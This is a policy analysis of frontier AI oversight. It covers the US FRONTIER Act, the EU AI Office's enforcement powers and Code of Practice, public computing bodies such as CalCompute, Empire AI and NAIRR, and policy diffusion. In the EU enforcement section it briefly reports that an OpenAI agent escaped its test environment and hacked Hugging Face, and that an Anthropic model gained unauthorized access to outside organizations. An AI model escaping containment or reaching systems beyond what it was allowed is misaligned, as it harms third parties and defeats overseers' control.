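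The Under Secretary would have many duties to fund. Besides writing the three sets of rules, the official would have to set up secure channels for incident reports and internal-risk summaries within 180 days, without inheriting any staff. The Under Secretary would then have to license IVOs, review the framework rules every year and review every report that a developer sends. None of this work could start until someone appointed the Under Secretary, and the 180 days would already be running.

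The November revisions deal with part of this problem. A named office is easier for Congress to fund and harder for a Secretary to ignore than a title in a list of definitions. Senate confirmation adds authority but also delay, because a president has to find a nominee and senators have to vote. The revised bill would be stronger if its deadlines ran from the day the office opened, or if it named an official to do the work until the Senate confirmed someone. With either change, Congress would still have to appropriate money.

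### Employees who report a danger

The June draft's table of contents lists a section on "anti-retaliation protection for AI whistleblowers", but the July bill has no such section. ARI says that the bill therefore gives whistleblowers no avenue for reporting violations. This is slightly overstated, because the bill's confidential channel for critical safety incidents is open to any "member of the public", including a company's own engineers. An engineer could use it to report that a model had escaped, but nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing the engineer afterward. The channel also covers only incidents, so it is not meant for reports that a company's framework is a sham.

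This omission does more damage here than it would in most regulatory laws. The Under Secretary has no express power to subpoena documents or visit a developer, and an incident report has to include little more than a date and an explanation of why the event qualifies. For developers without an IVO, a worried employee may be the government's only source besides the company. Restoring the June section would fix this at very little cost to the government.

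Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and an original cosponsor, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). His request followed an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The July text would require developers to report losing control of a model but does not specifically require them to keep it contained.

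The November revisions most clearly address the structure of the office, one of the three weaknesses. Whether they fix the other two depends on the exact wording, which a summary cannot supply. For example, a power to "adjust" the threshold would allow it to be lowered as well as raised, while a power to "update" it upward for inflation would not fix the problem.

### Two rival frameworks

The same day Trahan published her revisions, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, have outsiders check developers' work, impose civil penalties and let the government stop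 a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

The SAFE AI Act is similar in substance to the FRONTIER Act. The clearest difference is that the SAFE AI Act would set a federal minimum, so states could require more. It is also at an earlier stage, since its sponsors are still asking experts to comment on the legal text.

The FRONTIER Act's approach to state law matches what a coalition of advocacy groups asked of the Senate in a September letter, published by ARI (2026). The groups also wanted mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government rather than AI companies. The Act meets the request for audits and partly meets the request for government standards, because the regulator would set minimum requirements for frameworks. But developers would still write the frameworks, and private assessors would decide what counts as an acceptable risk.

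In the Senate, Maria Cantwell of Washington has her own framework. She is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, which would probably have to approve any bill that creates a regulator in the Commerce Department. Her record suggests that she supports establishing a technical agency by law. Her Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024 would have written the AI Safety Institute into statute but kept its standards voluntary. The FRONTIER Act would make some standards binding, so its supporters would have to persuade senators on her committee to go further than her bill did.

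Like the other pending bills, H.R. 9925 lapses on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. If it lapses, the sponsors would have to introduce a new bill, which would be the natural place for the November revisions.

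## The European Union's AI Office

The European Union already has a regulator of the kind that the FRONTIER Act would create. Its AI Office can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models, tell a developer to fix a model or take it off the European market, and fine developers that refuse. These powers come from the AI Act, an EU law in force since August 2024. The Act's duties for model developers began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Office gained its powers on 2 August 2026. Developers do not need a licence or other permission from the Office to release a model.

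### Inside the Commission

The EU's AI Act defines the AI Office as a "function" of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and any reference to the Office means the Commission. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* quotes this definition. The Commission set up the Office in January 2024 within its digital policy department, whose annual management plan covers the Office's work, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office*. Holistic AI's *European Artificial Intelligence Office Established* reports that the European Parliament had wanted an independent body with its own legal personality.

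The Office is part of the European Commission and has no board of its own and no head with a protected term. The Commission decides whether to fine a developer, and it also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments, which gives the Office some protection from those governments but none from the Commission's own priorities.

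An independent agency might have had weaker powers than the AI Office. Since *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), case law has limited how much discretion EU institutions may delegate to outside bodies, and deciding that a model is too risky to sell takes a lot of discretion.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Office has 145 staff in six teams, with 34 people on regulation and compliance, 38 on AI safety and the other 73 in the remaining teams. The Office also coordinates innovation policy, so it both promotes and regulates AI. The US Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission because it combined these two roles.

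The AI Office is funded from the EU budget. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, entitles the Office to "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so Parliament and the member states can still vote it less money than it needs. Model developers pay no supervision fee under the AI Act, whereas the largest online platforms pay the Commission one every year under the Digital Services Act.

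### From a request to a recall

The Office's powers over models are in four provisions of the act's official online edition, the European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*. In a typical case, the Office would use them in this order:

1. It requests the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The developer must answer by the deadline in the request.
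2. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts to do so. It must first consult a board of member state representatives.
3. It requests measures. These can be steps to comply with the act, safeguards against a serious risk that the evaluation found, or restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.
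4. It fines a developer that has intentionally or negligently broken the act, given misleading information, or refused access or a requested measure.

The second step goes well beyond the American state laws. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include source code, model weights and everything the developer's employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the testers try. An expert's contracts with any developer in the previous 12 months are considered when judging the expert's independence.

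The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that is:

0.03 × €50 billion = €1.5 billion

New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. Before fining a developer, the European Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

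Article 93 uses the term "requests", but a developer that refuses one risks a fine. The article on fines does not let the Commission impose a daily penalty for continued refusal. If a rich developer paid the fine and kept its model on sale, the Commission would presumably have to start another case.

The Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage and a preliminary finding that the developer has infringed the act. The clause doesn't limit how long the measures can last, whereas a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would lapse after 45 days. The clause may also be open to challenge, because the Commission wrote it under a power to set "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fines, and none of the four articles mentions interim measures.

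### A presumption at 10^25 operations

All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with an equivalent impact. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold.

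A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations would fall outside the laws of California, New York and Illinois, but the EU would presume that it poses systemic risk. The EU also has no revenue test, so a start-up that trained it would have the same duties as Google.

California's threshold is a strict cutoff, whereas the EU's mainly determines who bears the burden of proof. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It can then argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that this argument must be based on the model's capabilities.

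The Commission must justify designating a model that falls below the threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* include the model's parameters, training data and computing, and the full list also covers its benchmark performance and number of users. The Commission could therefore designate a small model that was unusually good at hacking, which the Under Secretary could not do under the FRONTIER Act.

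The Commission can also raise or lower the threshold by a delegated act, a regulation that amends details of a law. Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the change within three months, or six if either extends the period. This is slower than an ordinary agency rule but much faster than a new statute. The Commission may need to raise the threshold as well as lower it. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cited an estimate that training at this level cost tens of millions of euros, and as that price falls, many unremarkable models will cross the threshold.

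### How the Code of Practice fills in the law

The act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It does not specify how much testing is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns those duties into specific commitments.

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about a thousand companies, academics and civil society groups. The experts included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who was first author on *Frontier AI Regulation*. The Commission and the member states' board then judged the Code adequate.

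The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Broadly, a developer writes a framework that divides risk into tiers, usually by what a model can do, and states which safeguards each tier requires. For each model, it then analyses at least four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It may proceed with the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It reports its reasoning and test results to the Office around the time of release, and normally has outside evaluators test the model too.

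The Office receives the full framework, while New York's office may see only the redacted version that the public sees. The Code's incident rules are also broader than those of the American states. The first report is due within:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights
- 10 days for a death
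- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

A stolen model would therefore require a report even if nobody had been hurt.

The Code lets each developer set its own criteria for acceptable risk, a weakness it shares with the American frameworks. But the Office can question those criteria and test the model, which makes it harder for a developer to defend lenient ones.

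Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to Soares. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the act. Meta has to show this another way and, according to Euronews (2025), can expect more scrutiny. The Commission also takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

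The benefit has limits, because following the Code does not create a legal presumption that a developer complies. Companies can get that presumption by following a harmonised standard, which applies to the legal requirements the standard covers. European standards organizations write these formal technical standards at the Commission's request, and they take much longer to agree than the Code did. The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. They were so late that the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties they were meant to support, from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Code took less than a year, and the rules for models took effect on time.

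### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus kept model developers' duties but weakened the Code's potential legal force. The original act let the Commission give a code "general validity", which could have extended its terms to companies that had not signed. The amendment removed that power, so the Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result.

It also gave the Office sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities, which would otherwise have supervised many of these systems, are running late. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, only eight of the 27 member states had given the Commission their central contact point by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

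For these systems, the Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and recover its enforcement costs from a company that broke the rules. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. For the company with a €50 billion turnover, that would be:

0.05 × (€50 billion ÷ 365) ≈ €6.8 million a day

The Office has stronger tools for supervising a chatbot than for supervising the model inside it, even though dangers such as help with weapons come from the model.

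### The first months of enforcement

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers. Mätzler adds that developers with systemic-risk models received extra questions. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies got requests, some about safety and others about copyright and training data.

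Two incidents that summer made the safety questions more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

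In October, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. SB 53 gives no California agency an express power to ask such follow-up questions. So far, however, the Office's publicly reported enforcement against model developers consists of questions and warnings.

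Legal experts disagree about whether the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers a model's escape from a test. The act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so a developer could argue that such an escape is outside the law. But the act also requires developers to mitigate systemic risks that stem from a model's "development", which suggests that it covers these escapes. This second reading better fits a law meant to prevent loss of control, since a model can escape before anyone sells it. The argument for it is weakest when the developer never intends to release the model in Europe.

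### Too weak, too political or too heavy?

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an advocacy group, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The Office has more than 30 companies to question, so it has about one enforcement worker per company. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. The Office can also draw on the scientific panel and hire outside experts, but they cannot replace permanent staff who follow one developer closely for years.

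Political pressure may be harder to fix. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law for digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The fine is some evidence that the Commission will act despite such threats. But commissioners could quietly decide not to open a case against an AI developer, and outsiders would find that harder to detect than a withdrawn fine. Touzet's group and others urged the Commission to use its powers early, arguing that the first three to six months would "set the tone for years".

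When Meta refused to sign the Code, it said the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. That same month, the leaders of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the act's main duties, including those for models. The Commission responded with guidelines and a help desk, and later with the Omnibus, which delayed the duties for high-risk systems but not those for models. Its case for not delaying the model duties is reasonable, because the systemic-risk duties fall on a handful of companies that can afford them. If computing gets cheaper and the Commission leaves the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations, those duties will reach more companies, including some less able to afford them.

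## Public computing bodies: CalCompute, Empire AI and the National AI Research Resource

Unlike the EU's AI Office, university researchers in California or New York cannot demand a model's code and weights. Even if they had the weights, they might lack the computers to run the model. Some bills that would regulate frontier developers therefore also propose public compute, meaning computing power that government owns, funds or allocates for research.

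### Why bills about AI risk pay for computers

Outside research on frontier models depends heavily on the companies that build them. If a company offers a model only through its own servers, researchers have to accept the company's terms and prices, and the company can close their accounts. Researchers who want to study how a model works internally need its weights, so they usually have to choose a model with public weights and find hardware with enough memory to hold them.

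Suppose such a model has 1 trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, and the researcher has accelerators (the specialized chips that run AI models) with 80 gigabytes of memory each:

10^12 ÷ (80 × 10^9) = 12.5

The model needs at least 13 accelerators, not counting room for working data. Accelerators usually come in servers of eight, so the researcher needs two servers. Renting all 16 accelerators at $3 an hour each would cost about $420,000 a year, which a frontier developer could easily afford but which exceeds many research grants.

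The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made a similar case for the cluster in SB 53, arguing that universities normally study whether new technology is safe but lack the computing power to keep up with the largest developers. This is a good reason to fund public compute. A cluster would let researchers examine the inner workings of models with public weights, but to get the weights of the leading closed models they would still need the developer's consent or a law like the EU's.

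California's cluster was always meant for more than safety research. In 2024, Senator Scott Wiener's office said it would let start-ups, researchers and community groups take part in developing large AI systems. In Economic Security California Action's *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access* (2024), one of the bill's sponsors also listed disaster response as a benefit.

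A public computing cluster also gives more groups a reason to support a bill about catastrophic risk. The University of California and two large labour organizations registered their support for SB 53, which reserves seats for academics and labour representatives on the body that would plan the cluster. They may have had other reasons, but the early version of the bill in AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) was mainly about the cluster and protection for whistleblowers.

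### CalCompute: from a cluster to a plan for one

The July 2024 text of SB 1047 would have required California's Department of Technology to commission consultants to create a computing cluster called CalCompute. The cluster was to focus primarily on equitable innovation and research into the safe deployment of large models. A later text of the bill instead called for a consortium in the Government Operations Agency to develop a framework for the cluster. Newsom's veto ended both that plan and the bill's proposed regulator, and SB 53 revived only the consortium.

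The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* requires the framework to promote AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". At a minimum, the framework must widen access to computing and foster research that benefits the public. Safety research would qualify, but so would most other academic research, and the act reserves no computing time for testing frontier models.

The consortium would have 14 members:

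- The Secretary of Government Operations would appoint eight: four from the University of California, other research institutions and national laboratories, and four experts in technology and AI.
- The Speaker of the Assembly would appoint three representatives of labour organizations whose members AI affects.
- The Senate Rules Committee would appoint three representatives of other interested groups, such as ethicists and consumer advocates.

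The governor appoints the secretary, so the administration would in effect choose a majority. Members would receive expenses but no pay. No seat is reserved for the AI industry, but the section has no conflict-of-interest rule of its own, so a developer's employee could presumably serve as one of the four experts.

The agency is supposed to send the consortium's report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, and the consortium then dissolves. The report must survey California's existing computing platforms, estimate what CalCompute would cost to build and maintain, and suggest where the money could come from. It must also recommend who should run the cluster and how to decide which users and projects get time on it. The cluster must include a fully owned and hosted platform, so commercial cloud time could supplement the state's hardware but not replace it.

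The consortium must make reasonable efforts to place CalCompute within the University of California. The wording is cautious because the state constitution gives the university's regents broad independence, and the legislature cannot run the university like a state department. The university is a sensible host because it already operates the San Diego Supercomputer Center and employs many of the likely users. It could also accept private donations for the cluster. The statutory section doesn't limit who may give, so a frontier developer could help pay for a cluster meant to make researchers less dependent on such companies.

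### No money and no members

None of this takes effect until the legislature appropriates money for it. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reports that the Government Operations Agency estimated the cost of the consortium and its report at $2.5 million, mostly for contractors, but could not break the figure down. The committee thought the cost could range from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars to the low millions. It also warned that the University of California would face an unknown but potentially significant further cost if it had to operate the cluster.

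The state does not appear to have funded CalCompute. In May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, a private advocacy group, wrote that "No appropriation has yet been made" and, on its page about the consortium, that nobody had been appointed. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026), from the end of that month, lists five items for the Government Operations Agency, none of them CalCompute. The cluster is also missing from California State Budget's *General Government and Statewide Issues* (2026), the relevant chapter of the enacted budget's summary, and from LAO's *General Fund Discretionary Spending in the 2026‑27 Spending Plan* (2026), a list by the legislature's budget analysts. This is strong evidence but not proof, since a summary can omit small items.

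The sum is small for that budget. The analysts' list includes $5.3 million for stadium lighting at the University of California, Berkeley, about twice the estimate for the consortium. The budget also includes $1 million to extend Poppy, an AI assistant for state employees. California can evidently find money for AI, so the obstacle is low priority more than cost. Legislators may also have hesitated because paying for a plan would lead to a much larger request to build the cluster.

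The state's register of agency reports, under *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, still lists the framework as due on 1 January 2027, with no filing. If the legislature has appropriated no money, the duty to write the report has not yet taken effect, and the agency would probably not break the law by missing the date. Even if legislators appropriated the money now, three separate authorities would have to choose 14 people, and those people would have to write the report, all in less than four weeks.

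A nonprofit that also calls itself CalCompute is trying to fill the gap with its own framework report. The group, which says it is not a government agency, has asked donors for $3,700 for AI language models and $10,000 for computing to help write the report. Its request is about half of one percent of the state's estimate. The group can send its report to legislators, but that would not fulfill the agency's duty under SB 53.

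California's public colleges may build AI computing facilities before the state does. The University of California is considering its own AI data centers but has made no formal proposal, according to KQED's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026). The community colleges want $21 million from the state next year for a more independent AI network. These plans are mostly meant to provide cheaper and more private alternatives to commercial chatbots, but they could also give researchers useful hardware. In the same week, the University of California announced another agreement with OpenAI to provide ChatGPT to students, so a potential host of an independent cluster is also an AI developer's customer.

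### Empire AI: a cluster with members

New York started by funding buildings and computers rather than a report. Governor Hochul proposed Empire AI in January 2024, arguing that large technology companies' control of computing power left researchers, public interest organizations and small companies behind. The state budget funded it that spring, before the legislature passed the RAISE Act.

Empire AI is a nonprofit consortium of research institutions. Its founding members were New York's two public university systems (the State University of New York and the City University of New York), Columbia, Cornell, New York University, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and the Flatiron Institute, a research centre of the Simons Foundation. The University of Rochester, the Rochester Institute of Technology and the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai joined later. The consortium's computers are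 at the University at Buffalo, which is part of the State University of New York.

The founding plan combined up to $275 million from the state with at least $125 million from the institutions and private donors, including the Simons Foundation and Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg. The state's share was therefore about:

$275 million ÷ $400 million ≈ 69%

Later commitments raised the total above $500 million. Matching gives each side a reason to keep paying. A state that cut its grants would waste a machine that donors helped buy, and those donors might give less next time. Matching also favours institutions that can contribute money. A small private college outside the consortium may have good safety researchers but no access to the hardware.

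Empire AI's members govern it through its board, and researchers generally apply through their own institutions. This keeps the legislature out of decisions about individual projects. But the public pays for more than two thirds of the original plan and has no direct say over how much computing time goes to, for instance, testing models for dangerous capabilities rather than designing new materials.

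The first system, Alpha, went into service in 2024 with 96 Nvidia H100 accelerators. Its successor, Beta, has 288 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell accelerators, and the state says it is 11 times as powerful. If so, each Blackwell accelerator is nearly four times as powerful as an H100.

### The National AI Research Resource

The federal government has a bigger plan and has paid for little of it. In 2020 Congress ordered a task force to design a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared system of computers, data and software for American researchers. The task force's final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Most of it was for computing and other resources, which would get $750 million every two years:

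3 × $750 million = $2.25 billion

Most of the rest would pay an independent organization $55 million to $65 million a year to run the system. Spreading the purchases over time was a good idea because it would keep part of the system reasonably new. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, would administer the resource under a steering committee of federal agencies. Besides academics, small companies with certain federal research grants could use it.

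The NSF started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies and nonprofits. It relied on computers that agencies already had and on its partners' donations. Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits, and Nvidia offered $30 million in computing and software. The first call for proposals focused on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, so the pilot has had a clearer safety purpose than either state project.

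Donated resources let the pilot start without a new law, but they leave researchers dependent on developers. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society. A researcher who uses those credits to expose a serious flaw in an OpenAI model needs OpenAI's goodwill to get more. Even if OpenAI never retaliates, a cautious researcher may choose another topic. Donors can also direct the work by choosing which topics to support. Anthropic's offer, for example, was for researchers working on climate change.

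Only Congress can make the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) permanent. The CREATE AI Act, first introduced in 2023, would do so by writing it into law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer reintroduced the bill in March 2025. Each now also sponsors a frontier AI oversight proposal: Obernolte sponsors the FRONTIER Act, and Beyer sponsors the SAFE AI Act. Like the other pending bills, the CREATE AI Act will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless enacted by then. Passing it would not by itself fund the NAIRR.

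For now, the National AI Research Resource draws its money from the NSF's general research budget and from partners. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a "lean and sustainable" operation. The NSF then invited bids to run an operations centre for up to $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year. That yearly sum is roughly an eighth of what the task force wanted for operations alone, and it does not pay for a large computing cluster.

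Federal attention has also moved to the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department project to build AI supercomputers and a national research platform. It aims to double the productivity of federal research spending, and the NSF joined in 2026, according to FedScoop (2026). Outside scientists will probably be able to use some of its machines, as they can with the department's existing supercomputers. But a programme that serves federal research goals is a poor substitute for one that lets academics choose their own questions, especially awkward ones about the companies that supply the government.

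### Europe's co-funded AI factories

The European Union's AI factories are supercomputing centres with staff who help researchers and companies use them. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body that the EU and participating countries fund together, had selected 19 by October 2025. One of them uses JUPITER, a machine at Jülich in Germany with about 24,000 accelerators. Start-ups and smaller companies can apply for free computing time. The EU pays up to half the cost of a new AI supercomputer and the member states involved pay the rest. Each side receives computing time in proportion to its contribution, so a government that cuts its funding gets less time. This arrangement also gives Europe's regulator and its computing centres separate budgets and managers, so a developer that uses an AI factory does not depend on its regulator for computing time.

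### What 1,000 accelerators cost

A state that wanted a modest cluster might start with 1,000 accelerators. At an assumed price of $3 an hour each, which is within the range that cloud companies charged for H100s in 2025, a year's rent would be:

1,000 × $3 × 8,760 hours = $26.3 million

Each $1 increase in the hourly price adds $8.76 million to the total cost. The $2.5 million that California's agency wants for its planning report would cover about five weeks of renting this cluster.

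Owning the hardware, as CalCompute must, changes the calculation. Suppose each accelerator costs $40,000, including its share of servers and networking, and lasts four years. That is $10 million a year. Add $3 million for electricity and cooling and $4 million for staff, and the yearly cost is $17 million. If the state could instead rent by the hour and pay only for the time it used, owning would be cheaper only when researchers kept the machines busy for more than:

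$17 million ÷ $26.3 million ≈ 65% of the time

Shared academic clusters often have queues, so 65 percent is a realistic target. The greater risk is that the legislature pays for the machines but neglects the staff, or that the hardware stops being useful in less than four years.

The five main ways to fund a cluster fail differently.

| Model | Example | Who can withdraw support | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
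| Appropriation | CalCompute, if funded | Legislature | The budget disappears in a bad year |
| Matched philanthropy | Empire AI | State, members or donors | Institutions without money are left out |
| Donated cloud credits | NAIRR pilot | Each company | Researchers depend on the companies they study |
| User fees | Many university clusters | Users | Paying customers crowd out public work |
| Co-investment | European AI factories | EU or host country | Every large purchase needs several governments to agree |

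Donated credits are the weakest basis for safety research. They are also worth less than their stated value, because the donor values them at its own prices and can let them expire. User fees favor companies with commercial products, which can pay more easily than researchers who want to check whether those products are dangerous. Still, if the imagined state sold a fifth of its cluster's time to companies at $3 an hour, it would raise $5.3 million a year, nearly a third of the cost of ownership. It would have to cap the share, because a manager under budget pressure would otherwise keep increasing it.

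Matched funding seems the best of the five options for an American state, provided that the public money is committed for several years and frontier developers cannot be donors. Empire AI shows that a state can raise money this way. A plain appropriation is cleaner in principle, but a legislature can easily establish a computing body in law and then not fund it, as California has done so far.

### Are public clusters too small to matter?

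A common objection is that a public cluster will always be too small to compete and out of date soon after it opens. Public clusters are indeed far smaller than the largest private ones. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) that the largest operating AI data center, Colossus 2, has 946 megawatts of power for its computers. The public figures below are approximate, and those for Beta and the example cluster are calculated from typical power use per accelerator.

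| System | Accelerators | Power | Colossus 2 is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empire AI's Beta | 288 | 0.5 MW | 1,900 |
| Example state cluster | 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 630 |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 16 MW | 59 |

Beta could not realistically train a frontier model. If each accelerator can perform 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice, reaching the usual American compute threshold would take:

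10^26 ÷ (288 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 350 million seconds, or 11 years

The RAISE Act's exemption for Empire AI therefore makes little practical difference for now. It could matter if the consortium grew much larger, since being trained by a university does not make a model safer.

Governments can build on a larger scale when they share the cost with industry. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced a plan with Nvidia and Oracle for Solstice, a system of 100,000 Blackwell accelerators at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. On the same assumptions, it could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Industry would supply much of the investment and presumably expects a large share of the computing time in return.

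The objection is much weaker if the aim is to study models. Running an existing model takes far less computing than training one, and a cluster of 1,000 accelerators could hold 62 copies of the trillion-parameter model described earlier. Researchers could use them to test safeguards, look for hidden behaviour or repeat a developer's published experiments. Some safety questions require training large models from scratch, such as how the choice of training data affects a frontier model's honesty. On a state cluster, researchers can answer those only for smaller models, and the results may not carry over to larger ones.

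Ageing hardware is a manageable cost. An H100 can still run a safety test after a faster chip appears, though it takes longer and uses more electricity per result than the newer chip. A state would do better to replace a quarter of its accelerators each year than to buy them all at once. It would always have some recent ones and would avoid asking legislators for one huge sum every four years.

How managers divide the time matters as much as how many accelerators they have. If they split 1,000 accelerators equally among 200 projects, each project gets five, too few to load the trillion-parameter model. If the projects take turns instead, each can have 16 accelerators for about 30 percent of the year. Managers who try to please every department by giving each a small permanent share could easily leave a public cluster unable to do the research that justified it.

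### Who decides on access, and who oversees developers?

Nobody yet decides who may use CalCompute, because the consortium that would recommend a process has no members. Empire AI's member institutions largely decide who may use its computers. The NSF and its partner agencies review applications to the NAIRR pilot, though donors can restrict the resources they give. In Europe, EuroHPC and the countries that host the machines run the competitions for computing time.

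Access rules need to cover security as well as merit. A researcher who studies how easily someone can remove a model's safeguards may end up with a version that helps users plan attacks, and a university cluster with thousands of accounts is a poor place to store it. Managers will have to isolate such projects and screen the people who work on them, which adds cost and delay.

None of these bodies can legally demand a model, inspect a developer, fine it or stop a release, and SB 53 gives CalCompute no formal role in reviewing frontier AI frameworks or incident reports. Whether they should support the bodies that do oversee developers is an open question. New York's DIGIT office has no testing laboratory, and the RAISE Act gives it no reserved time on Empire AI. The private verifiers that California will approve, and the auditors that Illinois will require, may be small firms that cannot afford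 much hardware and, without public computing, would borrow it from the developer they are examining.

Reserving computing time for assessors would be cheap. Five percent of the 1,000-accelerator cluster is 50 accelerators, enough to run three copies of the trillion-parameter model all year, and they would rent for about $1.3 million. Assessors could begin at once on models with public weights. For a closed model, the developer would have to agree to put its weights on a public machine, and it could reasonably refuse because each extra copy could be stolen. Assessors would therefore often have to work on the developer's own computers, so their legal right of access matters more than the size of any public cluster.

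## How rules spread between states, and when federal law overrides them

From 2028, Illinois will give outside auditors a legal right to see a frontier developer's unredacted records. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress as H.R. 9925, would do the same nationally, in a section that follows the Illinois provision almost point by point. Political scientists use the term policy diffusion when one government's policy choices affect another's. Congress can also stop this process through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

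### Four ways a policy spreads

In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), the political scientists Charles Shipan and Craig Volden studied how restrictions on smoking spread among the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. They distinguished four mechanisms:

- Learning: a government adopts a policy because it seems to have worked elsewhere.
- Competition: a government considers what its neighbours' rules will do to its own economy. A city may fear that a smoking ban will send diners to the next town.
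- Imitation: a government copies a larger or more admired one without asking whether the policy worked.
- Coercion: another government forces or pressures it to act, or not to act.

They found evidence for all four. Imitation's effect faded sooner than the others did, and competition, imitation and coercion affected large cities less than small ones.

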